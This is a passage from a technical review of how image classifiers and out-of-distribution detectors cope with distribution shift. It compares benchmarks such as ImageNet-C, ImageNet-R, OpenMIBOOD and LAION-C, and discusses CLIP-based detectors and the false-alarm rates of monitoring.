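| Schirmer and colleagues | None | Optional | The error rates of the label source are known well enough |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | All images used for monitoring | None | Labelled images are a random sample |
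| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few | Optional | Labelled images are a random sample |

All the label-free methods also need labelled images from the old distribution. The monitors that use new labels can give a guarantee for any shift, but only if the operator picks the images to label at random. The error estimate will be too high if the operator labels only suspicious images and too low if they label only easy ones. The alarm also has to wait for the labels, so if experts take a month to label an image, it comes at least a month late.

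By comparison, the betting monitor by Bar and colleagues needs no labels, but its false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover alarms about harmless shifts.

Even with correct labels, a monitor of overall error would miss the ruined pictures from the old phone model, because they raise overall error by only 1.2 points and the tolerance is five. The operator would need a separate monitor for that phone. The error on its pictures rises from 20% to 80%, so perhaps 20 labelled pictures would be enough for an alarm. But the phone supplies only 2% of the images, so a random sample would need about 1,000 images to include 20 from it. Sampling directly from that phone would require far fewer labels, provided the operator knows in advance that this subgroup needs watching.

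## Do results on these sets carry over to deployment?

For classifiers, results on these sets carry over to some real shifts and not to others. Networks that do better on ImageNet-C's simulated blur also do better on real blurry photographs, though the gain is smaller. Some of the training methods that produce this gain barely help when a classifier is used in another country. There is much less evidence about detectors, but it suggests that a detector that ranks highly on ImageNet can do badly on other kinds of images.

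### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so a higher score on a shifted set may only mean that the network is better in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tried to separate this general improvement from robustness to shift.

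They took 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. Write β(a) for the prediction when the standard accuracy is a. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

The line is straight on a logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)). Suppose the shift lowers the logit by 0.6 for every ordinary network. A standard accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.15, which drops to 0.55, so β is 63%. The table applies this invented line to four networks.

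| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Predicted shifted accuracy (%) | Actual shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness | Change from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 63 | 63 | 0 | – |
| Larger | 80 | 69 | 69 | 0 | +6 |
| More varied training data | 76 | 63 | 66 | +3 | +3 |
| Adversarial training | 65 | 50 | 57 | +7 | −6 |

The larger network gains six points, which is no more than its standard accuracy predicts. Adversarial training has the highest effective robustness but makes the classifier less accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change from the same network without the special training. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

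"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of image corruption. The natural conditions used unmodified images from sources such as ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs of ImageNet's classes), ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes) and videos.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Comparisons with the other natural shifts gave similar results. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. On the sets collected separately from ImageNet, networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million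 other images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

These results are strong evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness. They are weaker evidence on whether simulated fog resembles real fog, because ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs with no particular corruption. Taori and colleagues also limit their claim to averages over many corruptions. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted the natural shifts better, although training on them didn't help.

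### A thousand blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of this work with a more direct test. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table compares error rates on these Real Blurry Images with average error rates on ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

| Classifier | Simulated blur, error (%) | Real blur, error (%) |
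|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 58 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

The networks rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the size of the gain doesn't carry over. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduces error by 20 points on ImageNet-C's simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur, so using the ImageNet-C figure to predict the benefit on real blur would overestimate it almost threefold.

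With 1,000 photographs, each error rate is also uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the ranking of networks with error rates between 54% and 55% is unreliable. The test covers only blur, not noise, fog or compression.

The reply also cited ImageNet-R, where training on altered photographs had lowered the error too. Taori and colleagues later confirmed this gain with their own measure, finding an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment and AugMix. Networks trained on more data reached up to 29.1 points. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how far to generalise from the results.

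*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and finds a very strong correlation between their performance under simulated corruptions at severity 3 and their performance on ACDC, a set of real driving images in adverse conditions. This supports using simulated weather to choose between networks for a car. But the study correlates raw performance, and networks that are better in general will tend to do better on both sets, which is the problem effective robustness was meant to solve.

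### Shops in France

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected StreetView StoreFronts, a dataset on which their own training methods failed. It contains Google street images of shopfronts in 20 classes, such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The classifiers trained on 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed only the camera, the year or the country.

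| Classifier | No change, error (%) | Older camera (%) | 2018 (%) | 2017 (%) | France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

The error roughly doubles from American to French shopfronts, whatever the training method. DeepAugment, which helped with blur and drawings, does slightly worse in France than no special training. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in building architecture and shop design, which a network would not learn from American shopfronts with altered textures.

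The comparison covers only ways of altering the training images, not, for example, larger pretrained networks, because the team could keep each version of the images for only 30 days. Machine-learning models also helped assign the labels, which may be less accurate in France. Despite these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness is a single property that ImageNet-C can measure.

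### When the same corruption keeps coming back

ImageNet-C can also make a classifier look worse than it would be in use. The standard test treats each image as if it were the first the classifier had processed with that corruption. But a camera with a dirty lens produces thousands of images with the same defect. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that a system can use those images to adapt, even without labels.

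Their method is the remedy that Jang and Chung later tried on Office-Home, which recalculates the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. With few new images, Schneider and colleagues mix the old values with the new ones:

average used = (N × training average + n × average on new images) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images and N sets how much weight the old average keeps. If N is 16 and a signal's average has moved from 0 to 3, the updated average is 1 with 8 new images and 2.4 with 64. The variance follows the same formula.

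| Images available for adaptation | ResNet-50's mCE |
|---|---|
| None (the standard test) | 76.7 |
| 1 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 65.0 |
| 50,000 | 62.2 |

This 14.5-point improvement requires no new training, but it depends on the images sharing a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the types and severities together, ResNet-50's error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The objection therefore applies to one factory camera or one car in a storm, but not to a photo app that receives pictures from thousands of phones in random order, unless the app adapts separately for each phone. The gain also disappeared for networks pretrained on billions of Instagram images, and the largest of them got slightly worse.

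A shift detector can therefore correctly flag fog that does less damage than ImageNet-C's error rates imply. The change in the signal averages and variances could itself serve as a warning, since Schneider and colleagues found that its size correlated with the error rate. A line fitted within one corruption type estimated accuracy to within one or two points, but when they fitted it on an extra corruption from the same group, such as a different blur, the estimates were off by 5 to 15 points. If the relation transfers that poorly between simulated blurs, an operator shouldn't expect it to hold unchanged on a real camera.

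### Detectors on aerial photographs

Real shifts are a harder test for detectors because several things change at once. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, and tested them on images from two independent collections, AID and UCMerced, using only the classes that the collections share. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on UCMerced, and a vision transformer's from 98.8% to 91.5%.

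They then asked single-image detectors to separate the UCMerced images from the familiar ones, using the ResNet-18.

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR@95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.4 | 83.0 |
| Maximum logit | 72.6 | 83.4 |
| ReAct | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.3 | 85.4 |

Mahalanobis has the highest AUROC of the four detectors but the worst FPR@95, so the ranking can change with the measure even on one pair of datasets. All the scores are poor if the aim is to flag every shifted image. But the classifier still labels 84% of the UCMerced images correctly. A detector that passed those images and flagged the rest would be excellent at catching mistakes, but passing them would lower its AUROC in the table.

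Window detectors did better, and they generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. A Cramér–von Mises test raised alarms on most shifted windows even at 16 images. This test adds up the differences between distributions over the whole range of a score, while the KS test uses only the largest difference. A detector based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, needed larger windows.

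Like the ImageNet experiments, these results show that pooling images helps. They don't establish which window test is best, because Almansour and Tonguz measure only the share of shifted windows that raise an alarm, not the false-alarm rate. Almansour and Tonguz also found that two libraries' versions of the same KS test took different amounts of time, so an operator has to test the software as well as the method.

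### Detectors on medical images

The largest of these field comparisons, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets in three groups, each with its own classifier. The first classifier sorts small crops from microscope slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and background. The second identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. The third uses brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without cognitive impairment.

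Each group includes images whose classes stay the same while their appearance changes. The shifted cell images come from a different scanner. In the surgery images, smoke from burned tissue fills part of the view. The shifted brain scans come from a withheld scanner model or use another type of MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag these images, because medical training data is often too scarce to make a classifier reliable on them. The last column covers larger changes, such as other tumour types, different instruments or brain lesions.

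| Detector | Cells, new scanners: AUROC (%) | Surgery, smoke (%) | Brain, new scanner or scan type (%) | Larger changes, average of three groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 54.5 | 32.0 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
| ViM | 59.7 | 72.4 | 98.8 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6 | 56.0 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 99.2 | 65.1 | 100.0 | 96.1 |

The ranking of detectors on ImageNet did not carry over to medical images. ViM scored 72.1% on the near-OOD images in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, four points below MSP, but beat MSP by more than 27 points on the medical images with larger changes. Detectors that use a network's features generally did better on medical images, while those that use its output probabilities did better on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make their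 features more compact, but they leave the cause open.

An AUROC of 32% for smoke means that the MSP gives a smoky frame higher confidence than a smoke-free one about two times in three. Results on ImageNet-C would lead one to expect the opposite, since its corruptions usually lower confidence. Confidence can also rise on unfamiliar instruments. When the surgery classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs. Validating the MSP on ImageNet-C would not reveal either failure.

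On ImageNet, ViM and Mahalanobis respond strongly to unusual appearance, and this finding does seem to carry over to medical images. The best medical detector, which measures Mahalanobis distance in many layers, appears to owe much of its success to the same sensitivity. It separated new tissue from familiar tissue almost perfectly when the species, tumour type, hospital and scanner had all changed, but did much worse on a new tumour type from the same hospital and scanner. A hospital could therefore use such a detector to flag images from unfamiliar scanners, but should not expect it to flag unfamiliar diseases reliably.

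The method's score also overstates how well it would work in deployment, because the method learns its layer weights from examples of both familiar and shifted images. An operator rarely has examples of a shift before it happens.

### Catching mistakes in WILDS

In their study of failure detection, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method consistently beat scores based on the plain softmax across six datasets. Two of the six, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

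The medical results, where the softmax did badly, are compatible with this one because the two studies set different tasks. Jaeger and colleagues reward a detector for flagging the classifier's mistakes, while Gutbrod and colleagues reward it for flagging a new scanner, even when the classifier's answer is right. The softmax is a better guide to mistakes than to unfamiliar appearance, as the experiments with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R also showed. So the effect of choosing what to reward may carry over to deployment better than any ranking of detectors does. This conclusion is tentative because a result over six datasets doesn't mean that the softmax did best on each.

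### Missing kinds of shift

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Office-Home leave out many changes that a deployed system meets.

Moving a classifier to a new hospital changes the imaging equipment, the patients and the way staff take pictures, all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that laboratory-tuned classifiers for diabetic eye disease performed worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the field. ImageNet-C's corruptions can imitate blur in a retinal image, but not the combined changes that come with a different clinic.

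Geography changes the objects themselves, as with the French shopfronts. A stove or a toothbrush can look quite different from one home to another without any blur or change of artistic style. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) criticises ImageNet-C and similar sets for relying on artificial corruptions or predefined criteria. It instead uses photographs of household objects from many regions, including some from DollarStreet, which covers 54 countries.

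**Mixed shifts** are rare in ImageNet-C, where each image has a single corruption, but normal in deployment. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) builds a test from a related collection of photographs, with homes in North America and Europe as the source and homes in Africa, Asia and South America as the target. The two groups differ in both the objects' surroundings and the mix of subtypes within a category. Detecting the combined shift doesn't show an operator which part is harmful.

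Class proportions don't change in the full ImageNet-C and change only slightly in Office-Home. In deployment, they can change together with the background. For example, moving a wildlife camera from a river to a forest changes both how often it photographs each animal and the scenery behind them.

These sets also lack objects that are partly hidden, as Laugros and colleagues noted, or far away. On another dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, made up of clothing photographs, a classifier's mean average precision (higher is better) fell from 77.6 to 41.2 when something covered much of the garment, and to 39.4 when the garment was small in the frame.

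**Gradual drift** is less well documented. The shopfront images from 2017 and 2018 are the closest thing to a test of slow change, and ResNet-50's accuracy on them was at most 1.1 points lower than on the 2019 images. But two years is short, and the test ran backwards in time. Surgical smoke can build up over minutes, but Gutbrod and colleagues sorted the frames into three levels of smoke and didn't measure how soon a detector would raise an alarm as the smoke thickened.

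**Seasonal change** is the shift these sets test least well. Almansour and Tonguz name it as a common cause of shift in aerial images, but their two target collections mix season with place, sensor and other factors. ImageNet-C's snow and frost corruptions are no substitute, because they add white marks to a summer photograph but leave the leaves on the trees.

### One shifted image in a thousand

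In the earlier example with one OOD picture in 100, only about 3% of the MSP's flags were correct. Even a much better detector raises mostly false alarms when shifted images are rarer still. If one image in 1,000 is shifted, a detector that flags 95% of shifted images and 5% of familiar ones would flag 95 shifted images and 4,995 familiar ones in a set of 100,000.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
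| Shifted | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of shifted and familiar images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. When only one image in 1,000 is shifted, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 familiar images, while still catching 95% of the shifted ones, for half its alarms to be correct.

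The detector in this example is also far better than those in the field studies. Its error rates correspond to an AUROC of 99% if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The MSP on the aerial images had an AUROC of 72.4% and an FPR@95 of 83.0%. If the shifted images are the positive group, the MSP catches 95 of the 100 shifted images but also flags nearly 83,000 familiar ones, so about 0.1% of its alarms are correct. If the familiar images are the positive group, it catches only 17 shifted images and flags 4,995 familiar ones, so about 0.3% of its alarms are correct.

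Testing in windows doesn't remove the problem by itself. If one window in 1,000 has shifted and the test has a power of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, again only 2% of the alarms are right. Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the shift lasts. Suppose the operator acts only after two alarms in a row, false alarms in different windows are independent, and one pair of windows in 1,000 has shifted throughout. A shifted pair then triggers action with a probability of 0.95², or 90%, and a clean pair with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. About 27% of the operator's interventions are justified, and with three alarms in a row the figure is 87%. This works for a lasting fault such as a broken lens, which will still be present in the third window. To catch a single photograph of an unknown species, the operator needs either a much lower false-positive rate or enough staff to check thousands of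 ordinary pictures.

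## Are these images still unfamiliar to current models?

Many of these images are familiar to current models. Web collections contain millions of drawings, so a network trained on them was trained on many pictures like those in ImageNet-R. Blurry and compressed pictures are common on the web too, but the detection scores of web-trained networks still change a lot on corrupted images.

An image is out of distribution only relative to particular training data. ImageNet-R was a shift for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, but Hendrycks and colleagues noted that it might not be one for a network pretrained on Instagram. Office-Home has had a similar problem from the start. Venkateswara and colleagues tested it with a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so when they used Clipart as the source domain and Real-World as the target, the target images partly resembled the network's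 pretraining data.

If a developer adds a final layer to CLIP and trains it on ImageNet, the resulting classifier has learned from both CLIP's pretraining data and ImageNet. Papers on detection usually treat only ImageNet as the in-distribution set. A window detector compares new images with a reference sample, which may differ from both training sets. If users of the photo app switch from photographs to drawings, the new images will differ from a reference sample of photographs, whatever the network was trained on. Pretraining affects whether the classifier can still label the drawings correctly and how clearly the change shows in its features and confidence.

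### Sorting web images into photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much of CLIP's performance on drawings comes from drawings in its training data. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 million.

They first labelled 19,000 of these images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. Their main criterion was texture. A picture counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, even if slightly blurry or watermarked, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back, counted as ambiguous.

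They then trained one network to recognise natural images and another to recognise renditions, and called an image ambiguous if the two disagreed. They also ran both networks with strict thresholds, at which 98% of the images accepted in a validation set had the right label. At its strict threshold, the rendition network detected only 35% of the renditions in the validation set, so the figures below for strict thresholds are lower bounds.

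| Collection | Renditions, strict (%) | Renditions, default (%) | Natural images, default (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION without near-duplicates | 7.9 | 13.9 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet training set | 0.4 | 1.2 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |

By the strict count, LAION has about 16 million renditions and ImageNet about 5,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labeled 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand and found only 22 natural images and another 119 that were ambiguous. These labels don't support their listing of ImageNet-R among the test sets in which at least 5% of the images come from the wrong domain.

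### What CLIP loses without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict thresholds to build a training set of 57 million natural images. They trained a CLIP network from scratch on this set and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The table shows accuracy on test sets from which they removed images of the wrong domain. The last column averages seven sets, including ImageNet-R.

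| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rises slightly. Training-set size can't explain this, because it is the same in all three rows. The relative loss was also similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. These networks are much weaker than the best CLIP models, so the exact loss may differ for those models. The filtering may also have changed which objects appear in the training set, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this.

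An earlier study had removed web images that closely resembled the test pictures from the training data, and CLIP still did well on drawings. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions. A network can apparently become familiar with drawings in general without training on any that closely resemble those in the test.

Removing renditions from ImageNet made no significant difference to a ResNet-50, which suggests that ImageNet-R was a fair test for the networks of its time.

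A model can become familiar with these kinds of images without a huge training set. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on 2.4 million images from several sources, including LAION. On a 100-class task, its average accuracy on four shifted sets, including ImageNet-R, was comparable to that of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. The number of training images is therefore a poor guide to familiarity, and a developer has to check what those images are.

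If a model has already seen drawings, its detector can look worse in an experiment that expects every shift to be flagged. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats ImageNet-R as OOD for CLIP networks adapted with one or four ImageNet photographs per class. It suggests that CLIP's strong generalisation makes these networks overconfident on such images, so they assign wrong labels. This is only a hypothesis, and a confident label may well be correct because ImageNet-R shows known classes. Full-spectrum detection would count accepting such a drawing as a success.

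### LAION-C, six distortions rarely found on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C has the same problem as ImageNet-R, because web images already include noise, blur and compression artefacts. They built a replacement from six distortions that should be rare even among hundreds of millions of web images:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar average colour.
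- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and offsets its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five levels, and at the highest level either people or an ordinary vision transformer does no better than chance. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, so chance accuracy is about 6%. Nineteen students classified distorted images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two seconds to answer.

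| Classifier | Average accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Glitched | Luminance checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

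The averages cover all six distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Each student worked on only two distortions, so the "best person" row combines different people, each of whom saw about 300 images per distortion.

The best network clearly outperforms people on the checkerboard and the stickers, but it may not be better at recognising the hidden objects. At the highest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks use the visible background instead.

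The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for web-trained networks. A search of LAION found images with similar corruptions. Networks also do much better on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C than on LAION-C. Finally, a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from CLIP features, is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

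These results are reasonable evidence that LAION-C is less familiar, but they don't establish that ImageNet-C is fully familiar. Finding some blurry web images doesn't show how common they are or how much a network learned from them. LAION-C may also be harder because it destroys more information, and the distance of 40 includes any difference between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs. Settling this would require removing the corrupted images from a web collection and retraining a network, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions.

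ImageNet-C also still has some value for comparing classifiers. For 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66 between the two tests. If there are no ties, the tests rank 83% of network pairs in the same order, since (1 + 0.66)/2 = 0.83.

### Training and tuning on the test corruptions

Augmentation, which alters training images to make a classifier more robust, can also make corruptions familiar to a network. Li and colleagues report a 2021 finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie that some augmentations work well on ImageNet-C only because they resemble its corruptions.

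Even when the 15 test corruptions are banned from training, a permitted augmentation can still resemble one of them. Training on speckle noise, for example, also makes a network more robust to Gaussian noise. To check for such overlap, researchers can apply the augmentation and the corruption to the same photographs and measure how similar the network's features are for the two results. They can also test on a suite with different corruptions, such as ImageNet-C̄. If much of an augmentation's gain came from its resemblance to the test corruptions, the gain should shrink on the new suite, much as the gain from DeepAugment and AugMix did on real blurry photographs.

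Li and colleagues show how much accuracy can rise when the training data includes every distortion in the test. To check that LAION-C was solvable, they trained a large CLIP-based network on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 45% to about 80% on mosaics. They don't recommend this method for making classifiers robust, because it doesn't show how a classifier would handle a distortion it wasn't trained on.

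Even detectors that involve no training carry the same risk, because many have settings to choose, such as which layers to read, how many neighbours to compare or where to cap large features. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 70%, and each measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72% on average. Reporting that score would make luck look like an improvement. A setting can also be truly better on these 15 corruptions but on no others, and a larger test set of the same corruptions wouldn't reveal that.

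Tuning on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions only partly avoids this, because two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, resemble corruptions in the standard set. A detector tuned on them may therefore score better on noise and blur than on unrelated corruptions. A stricter experiment would exclude whole families of corruptions from tuning, for instance by tuning on noise and blur and testing on weather and compression.

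### CLIP-based detectors on ImageNet-C

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* that the detection scores of web-trained networks change a lot on ImageNet-C. This suggests that its corruptions are still not fully familiar to these networks.

The simplest CLIP detectors are zero-shot, meaning they need no training images of the known classes. CLIP turns the picture and a caption for each known class, such as "a photo of a terrier", into lists of numbers, then computes how similar the picture's list is to each caption's. A detector called MCM applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest result as its score, much like the MSP. Few-shot detectors use a handful of labelled photographs to improve the captions.

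Noda and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, and put similar classes on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is a known class and the Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is a new one. They then added images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, split by class in the same way, so both the known and the new classes include corrupted images and renditions.

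| Detector | Clean ImageNet only, AUROC (%) | With shifted images added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MCM (zero-shot) | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| CLIPN-A (zero-shot) | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| CoOp (few-shot) | 76.6 | 69.4 |
| NegPrompt (few-shot) | 81.0 | 75.1 |

The losses in the table look moderate because only about 11% of the known-class images come from ImageNet-C. When Noda and colleagues scored each source separately, every detector's AUROC was more than 20% lower on ImageNet-C than on clean ImageNet. They don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative loss. For MCM, a 20% drop from 74.3% would leave about 54% if they mean percentage points or 59% if the loss is relative, neither far above chance.

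Renditions caused less trouble, with the zero-shot detectors doing almost as well on ImageNet-R as on the photographs of ImageNet-V2. The gap was larger for few-shot detectors, which had trained on ImageNet photographs. This fits the evidence that CLIP learned about drawings from the web and suggests that even a little extra training on photographs can weaken that advantage.

### How a correct label can come with a suspicious score

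A classifier is correct when the right class has the highest output, but a detection score also depends on the margin over the other classes. Noise can shrink that margin without changing the predicted class. The table gives invented similarities for a CLIP classifier with three classes. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so small differences between them can have a large effect on the probabilities.

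| Picture | Terrier | Beagle | Orange | Label | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean terrier | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.220 | Terrier | 99% |
| Noisy terrier | 0.260 | 0.250 | 0.220 | Terrier | 72% |
| Unknown animal | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.220 | Terrier | 79% |

The classifier labels both terriers correctly, so the noise doesn't reduce its accuracy. But the detector now wrongly ranks the noisy terrier as more suspicious than the unknown animal.

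Noda and colleagues corrupt the new classes as well, but this doesn't necessarily restore the order. If noise lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set on clean photographs would flag many more images of known classes. If noise lowers the scores of known classes more than those of new ones, the two groups overlap more and the AUROC falls too.

Real corruptions usually lower CLIP's accuracy too. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that most corruption types noticeably reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy even at severity 1. Some of the AUROC loss on ImageNet-C therefore probably comes from images that CLIP mislabels. To estimate how much, an experimenter could recompute the AUROC using only the images that CLIP labels correctly, as Yang and colleagues did for ordinary ImageNet networks.

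Accuracy can even improve while detection gets worse. Noda and colleagues report that CoOp's few-shot training raised CLIP's accuracy on wildlife-camera photographs from 8–15% to about 41%, but lowered its detection AUROC from 76.4% to 71.4%.

### Tracking the difference as the images change

A network may still be able to tell known classes from new ones even when a detector scores poorly on corrupted images. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), Lee, Yang and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs and five sets of unfamiliar images at severity 5. With a CLIP network, MCM's AUROC fell from 96.4% on clean images to 81.4%. The features of the two groups remained largely separate, but the direction that separated them had moved, so a fixed score no longer matched it.

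Their detector, DART, tries to follow that direction without labels. It keeps two points, the average features of images it believes to be known and of images it believes to be new. For each new image, it measures the distance to both points and computes

score = distance to the "new" point / (distance to the "known" point + distance to the "new" point)

DART scores an image by its distances from a "known" point and a "new" point. An image at a distance of 2 from the known point and 6 from the new one scores 6/8, or 0.75, so it is probably known. DART splits each batch into two groups by this score and moves each point towards its group's average. It has no points for the first batch, so it uses MCM instead. Its AUROC is 96.3% on the corrupted images and 99.7% on the clean ones.

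The test conditions favour this approach. In the main experiments, half of each batch consists of new images, all from one dataset. DART can therefore learn what distinguishes that dataset from ImageNet, which may include its source or typical backgrounds as well as its classes. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five unfamiliar sets in a ResNet-50 test, the AUROC fell to 68.1%. They report that DART still works when only 1% of the images are new, if it starts with good estimates of the two points. In the photo app, unknown species might be even rarer and look nothing like one another.

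DART's published tests also use the 15 standard corruptions throughout. Some of the experiments that justify its individual parts use shot noise and JPEG compression, two of the corruptions that also count towards the final score. A test on LAION-C's distortions would give better evidence that DART can follow an unfamiliar shift.

### Pictures that CLIP still handles badly

Web-trained networks do have weaknesses, but ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R don't test all of them. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for testing CLIP-based detectors mostly in CLIP's "comfort zone", meaning natural pictures of single objects. They point out that CLIP's accuracy drops sharply on textures and satellite images.

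The results from Noda and colleagues on satellite images of buildings and land use support this. The images weren't corrupted or drawn, but zero-shot CLIP labelled only 20% to 23% of those from known classes correctly, and MCM separated known from new classes with an AUROC of 52.8%, barely better than chance. A good detection score on ImageNet-R would be little reassurance to a developer who wants to use CLIP on satellite images.
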